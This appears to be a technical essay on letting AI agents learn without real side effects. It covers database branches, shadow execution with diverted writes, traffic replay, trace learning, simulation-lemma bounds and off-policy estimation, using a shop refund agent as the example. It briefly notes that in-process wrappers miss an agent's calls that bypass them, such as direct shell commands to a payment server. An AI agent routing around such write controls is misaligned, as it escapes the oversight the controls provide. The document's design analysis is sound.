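Comparing rows also misses conflicts between different rows. Suppose the agent's branch adds a refund for the water bottle while a clerk adds one in the live database. The refunds are separate new rows, so the merge keeps both and the shop pays twice. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives an example from programming, where this kind of conflict is called write skew. One agent deletes a definition because nothing refers to it, while another adds a reference because the definition exists. The proposed remedy is to track what each agent reads as well as what it writes, though nobody has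 settled how finely to do this without raising false alarms. A simpler precaution is to check the merged data against the shop's rules, such as a limit on total refunds per order, before it goes live.

When an agent's work spans several stores, it can also become visible after only some of them have merged it. *Chronos* (2026) reports a test in which each agent's report had to have matching records in two databases. When 32 agents merged into each database independently, only 10 runs completed, and a checker recorded 154 violations. Making the agents take turns prevented the violations but took 6,876 seconds, while the coordinated merges in Chronos took 378 seconds.

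BranchFS avoids merges by letting only the first branch commit, but this rule requires a frozen parent directory, and a shop can't freeze its order database for a ten-minute trial. If any change to the main database invalidated a branch, a busy shop's database would reject nearly all branches. A narrower rule would reject a branch only if someone else had changed one of the same records. Even then, the database would discard all of the rejected branch's changes, so if the agent corrected 500 addresses and a clerk edited one of them, the other 499 corrections would be lost too.

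Rebasing can save that work. The database creates a fresh branch from the current main store and reapplies the old branch's changes to it, so conflicts appear on the branch and the agent can repeat its tests before committing. But rebasing repeats the agent's changes without checking its reasons for making them. If the customer has since withdrawn her complaint, the database may still apply the refund without an error. The agent also earned its trial rewards on the old data, so a learning agent needs a new score for the rebased attempt.

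Many services leave merging to the user. Neon can't merge branches, and on Databricks's service data flows only from parent to child. To keep a tested change to the table layout, the user runs it again on the live database. Ang and colleagues say that only Dolt fully supports merging, although their feature table also lists it for TigerData and Xata.

### Old data and real customers

A branch goes out of date as soon as the parent changes. SingleStore's *Database Branching* describes the usual rule, under which updates do not pass between parent and branch. If the last water bottle sells an hour after the agent starts work, the branch still shows one in stock. An exchange for that bottle then succeeds in the branch, and rewarding an exchange the shop could not have fulfilled can distort what the agent learns.

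Neon can reset a branch to its parent's latest data, but this erases the agent's changes, so the natural time to refresh is between trials. How often to refresh depends on the task, since a shop may change its returns policy once a year and its stock levels every minute.

A fresh branch contains every real customer's name, address and order history. Ang and colleagues note in *Agentic Data Environments* that branching does not stop an agent from reading or leaking this data. Branches can also make access harder to withdraw. On Databricks' service, a permission change on one branch does not affect the others, so an agent barred from customer addresses in the live database can still read them on older branches. Deleting a customer's record from the live database also leaves copies in every branch made earlier. If the agent has copied the customer's details into its own memory, deleting the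 branches won't remove them.

Ang and colleagues propose that databases enforce rules about where information may flow, for example that one person's receipts may leave only as part of a total. They found that five database engines could enforce such rules with almost no slowdown on standard test queries. When asked to judge whether queries broke a trivial rule, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.4 on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms and has a perfect score of 1. Checking one query at a time still doesn't stop someone from comparing two permitted totals, one with a certain employee and one without her, to find exactly what she spent. A refund agent also has to read individual orders, so it can't work from totals alone.

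Masking replaces personal details with invented ones before the agent sees the data. It rewrites most of the customer table, so masking each branch separately would undo much of the saving from copy-on-write. The shop can instead mask one branch and create all the trial branches from it.

Masking makes the data less faithful, however. If five accounts at one address all claim refunds, replacing each address with a random one hides a likely fraud from the agent. Giving all five the same invented address preserves the pattern but makes the customers easier to identify. Customers' messages are even harder to mask, because a detail that identifies someone, such as an illness or a bereavement, may also be the reason for the refund request.

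## Shadow execution: real inputs with diverted writes

Shadow execution runs the agent on live requests and current data, and diverts only its writes. An agent on a database branch, by contrast, works with ageing data and receives no new customer requests. When the customer with the cracked water bottle gets in touch, the shadow agent reads her message and looks up her order, but the system logs its refund rather than issuing it. A clerk handles her request as usual.

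### The interception algorithm

A layer of software between the agent and its tools does the diverting. It has six jobs:

1. Intercept each tool call before it reaches the tool.
2. Classify the call as a read or a write.
3. Send reads to the live system.
4. Add writes to a log without carrying them out.
5. Answer each write with a plausible response, such as a success message.
6. Adjust the results of later reads to include the logged writes, so that the agent sees its own changes.

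The log resembles a branch's delta, except that it holds calls instead of changed data. Let $S_t$ be the contents of the live store at time $t$, and let $w_1$ to $w_n$ be the agent's writes. On a branch created at time 0, a query $q$ returns

$$q(w_n(\cdots w_1(S_0)))$$

In shadow execution, the same query returns

$$q(\hat{w}_n(\cdots \hat{w}_1(S_t)))$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is the layer's imitation of the write $w_i$. The branch performs real writes on old data, and the shadow layer performs imitation writes on current data. The agent's view is therefore only as accurate as the imitations.

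Simple tools leave out the last step. *Crate agent_shadow_mode*, the documentation of a small open-source library, shows a card-charging call that returns the status "shadowed" without running the real function. If the agent then checked the live payment records for the charge, it would find nothing and might well try to charge the card again.

The layer also has to catch every call. A wrapper inside the agent's own program misses any call that bypasses it, such as a shell command that contacts the payment server directly. According to Cloudflare's *WriteGuard*, the company controls agents' writes at a shared gateway because controls on the user's side vary between agent programs and users can switch them off.

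GitHub, which hosts software projects, goes further and withholds write access from the agent. Its Agentic Workflows, released as a public preview in June (GitHub, 2026), run programming agents on jobs such as sorting bug reports. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the agent holds a read-only credential, so it cannot write to GitHub directly. When it asks to create an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks), a gateway checks the format of the request, appends it to a file and returns "success". A separate job, with credentials that the agent never sees, later carries out the request or, in a preview run, only displays it.

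### One refund in shadow

For the water bottle, a complete shadow layer would work as follows.

| The agent's call | What the layer does | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Queries the live database | Delivered, $54.04 |
| Refund $54.04 to the card | Logs the call and invents a payment identifier | Success, payment shadow-001 |
| Mark the order "return requested" and attach the payment | Logs the call | Success |
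| Look up the order again | Queries the live database and adds the logged change | Return requested, payment shadow-001 |
| Look up payment shadow-001 | Answers from the log | $54.04, completed |
| Email the customer | Logs the message | Sent |

The payment company has no record of the invented identifier shadow-001, so the layer must recognise it wherever the agent uses it. If the agent asks for the total refunded to that card this year, the layer has to add $54.04 to a sum that another company's server calculated. Every tool that could reveal the effect of a write needs a similar adjustment, and writing them all means reimplementing much of the shop's software.

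Another problem arises when the clerk refunds the same customer for real. The agent then sees two refunds, hers in the live records and its own in the log. The simplest remedy is to discard the log after each customer's request and start the agent from the records as they stood before the clerk acted.

GitHub uses placeholders similarly. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent that asks for a new issue in Jira, a task-tracking service, receives a temporary identifier, which it can use to comment on or label the issue later in the same run. A second kind of identifier stands for the queued request itself and, according to the documentation, "acknowledges recording, not execution success". Placeholders don't help with a step that needs the finished object. SSW, a software consultancy, cites a workflow whose second step links to issues from the first as a bad example, because those issues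 don't exist until the separate job has run.

### Wrong labels and missing responses

It is hard to tell which calls only read data and which write it. Many agents reach their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which lets a tool declare whether it only reads. According to the standard's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool with no declaration is treated as one that writes and may destroy data. Even a declared label is only a hint, and the agent's software must treat it as untrusted unless the tool comes from a trusted server. *Drift Detection*, the documentation of a small monitoring project, instead describes guessing from patterns in the tool's name whether a call is a read, write, deletion or administrative operation. Under this rule, a tool named get_return_label could be classified as a read even if every call bought postage from a courier.

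If the layer misclassifies a write as a read, the agent changes the main store. Misclassifying a read as a write is safe but undermines the agent's learning, because the agent receives an invented answer instead of real data. A cautious default that treats unlabeled tools as writes would therefore make an order-search tool return placeholders instead of orders if its developer forgot the label.

Some reads also change more than a server's log. *HTTP GET used for unsafe interactions (not good)*, a slide from the web standards body W3C, shows an "Add to Cart" button built as an ordinary link, which a program that fetches pages in advance could trigger. thoughtbot, another consultancy, quotes the web standard's own example, in which selecting an advertisement is a safe request but still charges an advertising account. These effects are real even in a shadow run, and they may happen twice, because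 the clerk's software may already have caused them for the same request.

Diverted writes also skip the checks the receiving server would have made. In GitHub's specification, the gateway checks only the format of a request, and a later job enforces limits on quantity. In one example, an agent requests five issues when the limit is three. The gateway returns "success" for each request, and the job later rejects all five. A refund agent would have the same problem if the payment company refused refunds on old charges. If training counts the layer's "success" as a reward, the agent learns to request refunds that would fail. An engineer can copy into the layer only the rules the shop knows about.

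The customer's replies also soon stop making sense, because she is answering the clerk rather than the shadow agent. If the agent offers a refund while the clerk asks for a photograph, the customer's next message contains a photograph. One remedy is to return the agent to the real conversation after every turn, so that each turn tests a single decision. Another is to have a language model play the customer, which turns the rest of the run into a simulation. Neither shows how this customer would have replied to the agent's offer.

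### Previewing a write or running it on a test target

What an agent learns from shadow execution depends on the feedback it receives, which differs considerably among the three main variants.

| Variant | Feedback on a refund | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Record the proposed write | An acknowledgement, and perhaps a reviewer's verdict | Whether the refund would go through |
| Run the write against a non-production target | A real success or error from a test system | Whether the live system would respond the same way |
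| Replay past traffic | The database's response to a different decision | What people would have done next |

GitHub offers the first variant as "staged mode". According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the agent does its full analysis, but the system skips every write and displays a preview that includes the title, text and labels. GitHub suggests running the workflow on a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the instructions and repeating until the output looks right. In this routine, the person who edits the instructions does the learning. To train the agent itself, someone would have to turn the reviewer's verdicts into rewards or stored memories.

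A project can also stage one kind of write and let others run, for example by previewing code changes while the agent posts real comments. A real comment could then announce a code change that doesn't exist. GitHub lets the agent name one operation as a prerequisite of another. A staged operation doesn't count as complete, so a comment that depends on it fails. Staging is less reliable for operations that users program themselves, because their code has to check a variable that indicates staged mode. If someone who writes a Slack notification forgets the check, the preview run can send a real message.

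A preview shows what the agent asked for, which may not be what would have run. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls from real Claude Code sessions. Among calls that carried program code, escape sequences or long text, the tool altered 12.0% before execution. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. Diagnoses based only on the session record attributed 95.1% of failures to the language model, although more than half arose between the model and the program. The study covered shell commands, and short structured calls such as refunds probably suffer less. But a shadow log that stops at the proposed call can't reveal such errors, and an agent that later learns from live failures could be penalized for mistakes it didn't make.

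The second variant, which GitHub calls shadow evaluation, does exercise that path. According to GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, staged mode shows what the workflow would do, while shadow evaluation shows whether the real write path behaves correctly on a safe target. GitHub recommends shadow evaluation when maintainers need to test permissions, simultaneous writes or the removal of duplicates, or to inspect the resulting state. A typical setup has one repository for live events, another for predictions and corrections, and a temporary third for the agent's writes.

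For the refund agent, the equivalent is a test account with the payment company. A malformed amount now produces a real error, and a second refund of the same charge may be correctly refused. But the test account isn't connected to the customer's bank, so the agent can't find out that her card has expired. A test target also needs records that match the real ones. If this morning's order is missing, the refund fails for a reason unrelated to the agent's decision.

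With either variant, the shop can later compare the agent's choice with the clerk's. GitHub advises saving each prediction when the workflow makes it, rather than reconstructing it from logs, and recording who made each later correction and whether it was manual. The record of corrections matters for learning because if a script closes every request after 30 days, a closed request is no evidence that a clerk rejected the refund. Even agreement with clerks' actual decisions is a limited target, because it rewards the agent for copying them, and when the agent and a clerk disagree, the shop sees only the result of the clerk's choice.

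### Replaying past requests

Replay takes its inputs from recorded traffic, so the agent can practise on last month's refund requests as often as training requires. Restoring the conditions of each request, including what other users were doing at that moment, is difficult. *R3* (Li, Kraft and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this for applications that keep their shared data in a database. It was intended for developers who want to reproduce a bug or test a fix on old requests.

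R3 records each request's input, the transactions it caused and the snapshot of the database that each transaction saw. To replay a period, it restores a test database to its state just before the first request, then runs the transactions in the order in which they originally started. It holds back each transaction's changes until just before it runs the first later transaction that originally saw them, so every transaction sees the same data as it did the first time.

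This precision matters because some faults appear only when requests overlap. In Moodle, an online education platform, one transaction checked whether a user was already subscribed to a forum and another added the subscription, so two simultaneous requests could each find no subscription and add one. A refund tool that checks for an earlier refund in one step and pays in the next has the same flaw. A replay that ran the requests one after another would miss it.

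Recording costs little. It slowed simple lookups by up to 25% and complex transactions by less than 0.1%, and it took 42 to 100 bytes per request. At the upper figure and 1,000 requests a second, a 1 TB disk holds

$$\frac{10^{12}}{100 \times 1{,}000 \times 86{,}400} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

of traffic. R3 can also run changed code on the old requests, which Li, Kraft and colleagues call retroaction. This took 0.11 to 0.78 times as long as the original execution, partly because R3 skips kinds of request that the change can't affect. A language-model agent would add its own thinking time.

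Retroaction comes closest to what a learning agent needs, since it shows how the database responds to a decision that nobody made at the time. But Li and colleagues state that there is "no ground truth" for executions that never happened. R3 only preserves the original order and overlap of transactions as far as it can, so that developers can make a fair comparison. It can skip old requests but can't alter them or add new ones. If the agent asks last month's customer for a photograph, the recording contains no reply. If it refuses a refund that she originally received, her next recorded message may still thank the shop for it.

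The R3 paper gives an example from online shopping. A developer doubles the price of an item and reruns past orders to recalculate the shipping fees. The replay processes every order at the new price, although some customers might not have bought the item at twice the price. Li and colleagues suggest that such corrections may need human intervention and a record of which requests caused which others. That record would identify the doubtful orders, but it wouldn't show which customers would have bought the item anyway.

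Two of R3's assumptions also fit agents poorly. R3 requires the same input and data to always produce the same result, but a language model can answer the same request differently. It also assumes that calls to outside services are idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. If the agent refunds a different amount during a retroactive run, it sends a new call rather than repeating the old one. Replay therefore still needs a layer that diverts payments and emails, which brings the same problems with invented responses.

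### Glean's trace learning

Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, uses diverted writes for learning in its customers' systems. Glean's *Trace learning for self-improving agents* describes how the company samples traces, or recorded runs of real tasks, and then runs new attempts at those tasks. When an attempt would write to Google Drive, Salesforce, Jira, Asana or Slack, the system replays the action "in a shadow path without touching production data".

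A "teacher" agent with a large reasoning budget and broad access to tools makes one attempt at a task, and several "student" agents make others under the cost, time and tool limits of normal use. Glean scores the strategies on correctness, use of tools, efficiency and fit with user feedback, and condenses the best student strategies into short notes. The agent retrieves the relevant notes for similar tasks, and the model's weights stay the same. One note from Glean's own sales records is an instruction to add a dated section to a long customer narrative instead of overwriting it. An agent can learn this safer way to write without overwriting anyone's real text.

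Glean found that a single teacher attempt was not reliable enough to learn from, even at the highest reasoning effort. Its system therefore extracts factual claims from several attempts and checks whether they agree. If they conflict, it looks for the answer with Glean's search tool, and if that fails, it learns nothing from the task. This should prevent many false lessons, but agreement is weaker evidence about writes than about facts, because all the agents will agree that a write succeeded if the shadow path wrongly reports success to each of them. Search can confirm which sales record is current, but not that Salesforce would have accepted an update.

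Glean describes the shadow path in two sentences and doesn't say what responses diverted writes return. It also publishes no before-and-after results for trace learning. It says only that notes about individual users' preferences had "a significant impact on performance". The *Glean Agents* entry in AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, lists a 94% task-completeness score that Glean reports for the engine behind its agents. The index found no third-party testing.

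Research on similar methods does provide numbers. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) also describes turning past runs into stored guidance. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the guidance raised the share of completed scenario goals by up to 14.3 percentage points on tasks the agent had not seen. On complex tasks the gain was 28.5 points, a relative increase of 149%, which implies a rise from about 19% to 48%. Google Research's *ReasoningBank*, from which Glean says it adopted the comparison of successful and failed runs, reports tests on WebArena and SWE-bench Verified. In all three benchmarks, an agent's writes take effect inside the test environment. The results support learning from past runs, but they don't measure how much of the benefit remains when the agent receives invented responses to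 its writes.

The more direct test would compare shadow results with what happened to the same kinds of action after they went live. Neither GitHub's guidance nor Glean's account includes such a comparison. A shop that saved its agent's predictions could make one with fairly little work. For refunds that a clerk later submitted in the same amount to the same card, it could count how often the layer had returned "success" and the payment company then refused.

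## What an agent cannot learn when its writes do not take effect

Comparing a shadow layer's results with clerks' real refunds can reveal errors only for actions the clerks have taken. If no clerk has ever offered store credit, there is no real outcome to compare with the agent's isolated trials of it, and more trials won't produce one. Theory can quantify that loss, and the smaller losses that arise when a copy is slightly wrong or when the agent learns from other people's decisions.

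### Two shops that look identical on a branch

Suppose the refund agent can give a customer either cash or store credit. Cash is worth 0.5 to the shop on a scale from 0 to 1. Credit is worth 1 in Shop A, where customers spend it and come back, but 0 in Shop B, where they dispute the original charge with their bank. The two shops have the same software, orders and rules.

On a branch, issuing credit adds a row to a table and returns a success message in both shops. No customer receives the credit, so the agent's observations, and any rewards computed from them, are the same in both. However many trials it runs, the agent will offer credit with the same probability $p$ in either shop. Choosing the trials cleverly doesn't help, because the agent observes nothing that could lead it to choose differently in the two shops.

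Now the agent starts serving real customers. In Shop A it gives up 0.5 each time it pays cash, for an average loss of $0.5(1-p)$. In Shop B it gives up 0.5 each time it offers credit, for an average loss of $0.5p$. The two losses always have the same sum:

$$0.5(1-p) + 0.5p = 0.5$$

At least one of the two losses must therefore be 0.25 or more. An agent that tosses a coin loses exactly 0.25 per decision in both shops, and any other rule loses more in one of them.

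Ordinary training wouldn't produce the coin toss. If every completed credit earns the full reward on the branch, the agent learns to offer credit every time. In Shop B it then loses 0.5 per customer, twice the unavoidable minimum.

Knowledge from elsewhere can reduce the expected loss. If a manager who knows the trade estimates a 10% chance of being in Shop B, the expected loss from always offering credit is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ per decision. A language model trained on text about disputed charges may start with a similar estimate. But no number of further trials on the branch can improve that estimate.

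Even a few real outcomes change the picture quickly. Suppose each record in a log has an independent 1% chance of showing what happened after a real credit, and all customers of a shop react alike. The chance that none of $n$ records shows it is $0.99^n$, so the unavoidable loss falls to

$$0.25 \times 0.99^n$$

The loss is about 0.09 with 100 records and less than 0.002 with 500. If the chance is zero instead of 1%, the loss stays at 0.25 for any number of records. This is why a few real trials can reduce the loss so effectively.

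### How small errors in a copy add up

A copy may also produce the right kinds of consequences but with slightly wrong probabilities. The simulation lemma limits how far such errors can mislead an agent. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002, for errors measured separately for each possible next state. Later researchers restated it more simply, using two numbers.

The reward error $e_r$ is the largest difference between the real reward and the copy's reward for the same action in the same state. The transition error $e$ is the largest share of probability that the copy assigns to the wrong next states (the total variation distance). If card payments fail 3% of the time in reality and 2% in the copy, and nothing else differs, the transition error for that action is 0.01.

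Let rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor on later rewards, as before. For any fixed policy, the expected return in the copy then differs from the real one by at most

$$\frac{e_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This comes from comparing a run in the shop with a run in the copy, where both start from the same order and follow the same policy. $D$ is the largest possible difference between their expected returns.

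1. The rewards for the first action differ by at most $e_r$.
2. With probability at most $e$, the runs land in different states. At worst, one then earns the maximum reward forever and the other earns nothing, a difference of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This lies one step ahead, so it counts for $\gamma$ times as much.
3. Otherwise the runs land in the same state and face the original problem again, with a difference of at most $D$, also discounted by $\gamma$.

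Together these give

$$D \le e_r + \frac{\gamma\, e\, R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D$$

and solving for $D$ gives the bound.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, rewards between 0 and 1 and no reward error, the highest possible return is $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. A transition error of 0.01 allows a difference of

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01 \times 1}{0.05^2} = 3.8$$

or 19% of the maximum. A reward error of the same size would add only 0.2, since a wrong reward affects one step while a wrong state can affect every step that follows.

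The agent also uses the copy to choose a policy, which doubles the possible loss. Estimates from the copy may be 3.8 too low for the policy that is really best and 3.8 too high for another. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate could then fall short of the real best by up to 7.6. Lobel and Parr (2024) prove this doubling in general in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

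All of these figures are worst cases, and the standard formula overstates even the worst case. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the third step of the argument, which lets another 1% of probability go astray at every step, even in runs that have already gone wrong. Over a long enough run, this counts more than the whole probability. They instead track the share of probability on which the copy and the real system still agree, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-e)^t$. With exact rewards and $R_{\max} = 1$, their bound is

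$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

For a transition error of 0.01, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 398 | 133.1 |

At a discount factor of 0.995, the standard bound exceeds the highest possible return, so it provides no information. The newer bound can't be improved, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it. In the shop version of that case, the copy contains a customer who returns forever and earns the shop 1 on each visit, while the real customer has a 1% chance of leaving for good at each visit. With a discount factor of 0.95, she is worth 20 in the copy and about 16.8 in reality. The 1% error makes such a large difference because a customer who leaves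 never comes back.

Most errors are milder. Jamieson, in a University of Washington lecture on reinforcement learning, gives an exact equation for a copy with correct rewards:

$$Q^\pi - \hat{Q}^\pi = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat{P}^\pi)^{-1}(P - \hat{P})\,V^\pi$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the expected return after a given first action, $V^\pi$ is the expected return from each state, and $P$ holds the transition probabilities. A hat marks the copy's version. The term $(P-\hat{P})V^\pi$ is the difference that the copy's error makes to the expected value of the next state, and the inverse adds up those differences over all later steps. If the copy gives a parcel the wrong tracking number, the next state is wrong, but if it is worth just as much as the right one, the error costs nothing. If every action has a 1% chance of leading to a state worth 0.5 less than in the copy, the total is

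$$0.95 \times 20 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.095$$

which is one-fortieth of the standard bound.

An engineer can also get a reassuring but meaningless number from the lemma by using the average error for $e$, which is the largest error over all states and actions. Suppose 99 of 100 tool calls behave identically in the copy, but the hundredth, a refund, always ends differently. The average error is 1%, but $e$ is 1, and the formula gives 380 on a scale that ends at 20.

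Kearns and Singh used their lemma to show how an agent can explore an unknown environment efficiently, and their method depends on real trials. In each state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often, until it has tried every action enough times to estimate the results accurately. The state then counts as "known". When planning, the agent treats all unknown states as a single state with no reward. Kearns and Singh prove that it can then either get close to the best possible return within the known states or find a policy with a good chance of soon reaching an unknown one.

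Isolation can remove the second possibility. The refund agent can reach the point where it offers store credit, but it can't observe how the customer responds, so that state never becomes known in Kearns and Singh's sense, however often the agent returns to it.

### Learning from other people's decisions

Shadow execution and replay provide real outcomes, but only for the clerks' decisions. To use these records, the agent has to estimate from them how well its own policy would have done.

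The standard correction is importance weighting. It gives more weight to logged cases that the agent's policy would have made more likely, and less to the others. If $b$ is the clerks' policy and $\pi$ the agent's, a case with $H$ decisions receives the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{b(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the clerk's action at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the history up to that point. Multiplying each case's return by its weight and averaging gives a correct estimate in the long run, provided that the clerks sometimes take every action the agent would take.

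Suppose clerks choose between two options equally often, while the agent would always choose the first. At each decision the ratio is $1/0.5 = 2$ if the clerk chose the first option and 0 if not. Over ten decisions, only one case in 1,024 matches the agent's choices throughout. That case has a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and all the others have a weight of 0.

The estimate therefore becomes very unreliable as cases get longer. If the agent's choices always lead to a return of 1, an estimate based on a single decision needs 100 logged cases for a standard error of 0.1. With ten decisions the variance of the weight is 1,023, so the same precision requires

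$$\frac{1{,}023}{0.1^2} = 102{,}300$$

cases. The clerk's probabilities must also be known, and people don't record the odds that they would have done something else.

A better method can use logs more efficiently, but none can avoid this kind of growth in every environment. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a learner that receives a batch of records and can run no trials of its own. They assume a finite number of states $S$ and actions $A$, and a fixed logging policy chosen without knowledge of the environment. That policy considers only the current state, not earlier events. The learner must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in any environment of that size, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For tasks of $H$ steps, the number of episodes it needs grows at least in proportion to

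$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With four options, ten decisions and at least 11 states, the first factor is $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576.

The proof builds on a problem like a combination lock, where only one sequence of actions leads to the reward and a single mistake ruins the attempt. Records of random attempts rarely contain the full combination. An agent that can make its own attempts and see when it has gone wrong could learn the combination one step at a time, by returning to the furthest point reached and trying the next option. This takes at most $4 \times 10 = 40$ attempts.

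Xiao and colleagues show that the exponential bound still holds when the logging policy is already close to the best one and the learner only has to halve the remaining gap. If the logging policy prefers some actions to others, the bound gets worse, because each factor of $A$ becomes 1 divided by the probability of the rarest action. If the rarest action has a 1% chance at each of ten steps, for example, $4^{10}$ becomes $100^{10}$. The bound grows without limit as that chance approaches zero, which agrees with the example of the two shops, where nobody ever offers credit.

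Real logs are often easier to learn from than the worst case. Xiao and colleagues stress that learning from a batch is feasible when either the number of steps or the number of states is small. A refund that depends on one decision has an exponent of only 1. According to earlier results they discuss, if every relevant combination of state and action has a probability of at least $d_m$ in the records, about $H^3/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ episodes are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. As the number of steps increases, the number of episodes needed then grows exponentially only if $d_m$ shrinks exponentially.

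Xiao and colleagues say that nearly all the promising benchmark results for this kind of learning use data from a slightly randomised version of a near-optimal policy. They consider such data unrealistic. A shop whose experienced clerks sometimes make different choices may produce data fairly close to it, but clerks who follow the returns rules exactly produce little variation for an agent to learn from.

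The exponential term disappears if the learner can place the system in any state and try any action there. Xiao and colleagues report that the number of samples then grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) calls this access a generative model and distinguishes it from a local simulator, which can return only to states the learner has already seen. A database branch that the agent can reset resembles a local simulator, so there is a theoretical reason to expect that restoring states helps the agent learn.

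Neither kind of access guarantees fast learning in a very large environment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a learner which only searches a given set of policies can need an impractical number of samples, even when it has a local simulator and the set contains the best policy. A branch also can't restore a real customer's state of mind, so the agent can learn about her reactions only from the clerks' records.

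### What isolation changes in the refund example

Robotics researchers have long dealt with the difference between simulated and real performance, which they call the sim-to-real gap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies their approach to agents built on language models. It defines a policy's gap as its score in simulation minus its score in reality on the same measure, and traces the gap to four sources: what the agent observes, how its actions work, what happens next and how it is rewarded. For the refund agent, branches and shadow execution distort different items on this list.

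| Source of the gap | On a database branch | In shadow execution |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Ageing records, perhaps with masked addresses | Real messages and current records, but the customer is answering the clerk |
| Action | The refund tool works at once, while the live one may be slow | The layer records the call without running it |
| Transition | The database applies its own rules, but no bank or customer responds | An invented response stands in for the payment company's |
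| Reward | A correct order record counts as success, even if the customer never returns | A reviewer's verdict or agreement with the clerk replaces the result |

The transition and reward rows correspond to $e$ and $e_r$ in the simulation lemma. The other two rows fall outside it, because the lemma assumes that the agent sees the same state and performs the same action in both places. For example, if masked addresses make a fraudulent claim look honest, the agent behaves differently on the branch than it would in the shop, so the lemma compares the wrong policy.

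A good overall score can also hide large errors that cancel out. Refunds look better than they are on a branch where payments never fail, but they look worse if the branch also leaves out future orders from satisfied customers. The total gap could be close to zero while the agent still learns the wrong lesson about when to refund, so each source of error needs a separate check.

Many gaps can be closed without real writes. Liu and colleagues report, for example, that GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones, while the rate for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in the user's language when the tool expected English. A shop that tests its agent only on English messages would miss this problem, but could find it by adding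 Chinese messages on a branch. The shop could not learn on a branch what customers do with store credit, whatever messages it tested.

The size of each gap is harder to establish. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that disturbing an agent's observations lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while transition faults lowered it by about 30 and misleading reward information by about 40. However, they injected these faults into single-turn tasks and did not study isolated writes.

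### When isolation costs almost nothing

An agent loses very little by learning in isolation when its actions have deterministic effects that are confined to the copied state. Both errors in the simulation lemma are then zero, so every policy has the same value on the branch as in the real system. The agent can learn a fixed rule, such as the one against exchanging undelivered orders, from a single attempt.

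For this to work, the copy has to include everything the action reads or changes, and the reward has to depend only on those things. The rules of the order database usually meet these conditions. So do many programming tasks, where the agent edits files and a test suite in the same directory scores the result. But the test suite measures only whether the tests pass. If the real aim is fewer complaints about refunds, the reward depends on what customers do, which the copy doesn't include.

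The transition error is still zero when an action fails at random, as long as it fails equally often in the copy. The agent just needs more trials. Estimating a failure rate of about 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 attempts, which are much easier to run on a branch than with real customers.

Small dependencies on the outside world can break these conditions without warning. A rule that allows returns for 30 days depends on the current date, so the same request may succeed on the branch today and fail in the shop tomorrow. A change to an order may also trigger an email from another program. If the branch doesn't include that program, the agent sees an ordinary database update and learns nothing about the email or the customer's response.

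In most real tasks, only some decisions depend on how others, such as a bank or a customer, react. If one decision in ten does, the payoffs are those of the two shops, and the agent has learned the other nine perfectly, the unavoidable loss averages 0.025 per decision instead of 0.25.

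## Training in simulated environments and what transfers

A simulated environment includes a bank and customers, which a database branch does not. A program or a model produces their responses. The refund agent can offer store credit and get an answer from a simulated customer, but that answer can only reflect what went into the simulator. If the simulator has 5% of customers dispute the original charge, ten thousand trials will teach the agent that rate very precisely, even if the real rate at this shop is different.

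In their survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues distinguish symbolic environments, which follow rules written in code, from neural ones, in which a model generates each response. Code is more predictable, but someone has to write it for every system, while a language model can imitate many systems without that work. Training on live websites would also avoid the programming, but *WebHarbor* (2026) lists the obstacles: pages change, sites block automated visitors, access varies by region, and reinforcement learning needs resets that a live site doesn't offer. Hand-built copies of websites can be reset but cover few sites, and a copy that seems to work may still leak answers or leave out actions that the real site allows.

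### How a language model stands in for a real system

DreamGym is a training system from Meta and three universities. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, describe how it simulates one step. If the refund agent asked it to return $54.04 to a card, the step would go like this:

1. The simulator receives the task, the agent's request and everything that has happened in the run so far.
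2. A search adds the most similar steps from a store of earlier runs.
3. The model writes out its reasoning about what the request would cause.
4. It returns the next state and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise.

In symbols,

$$(\hat{s}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1}) = M(h_t, a_t, d_1, \ldots, d_k, g)$$

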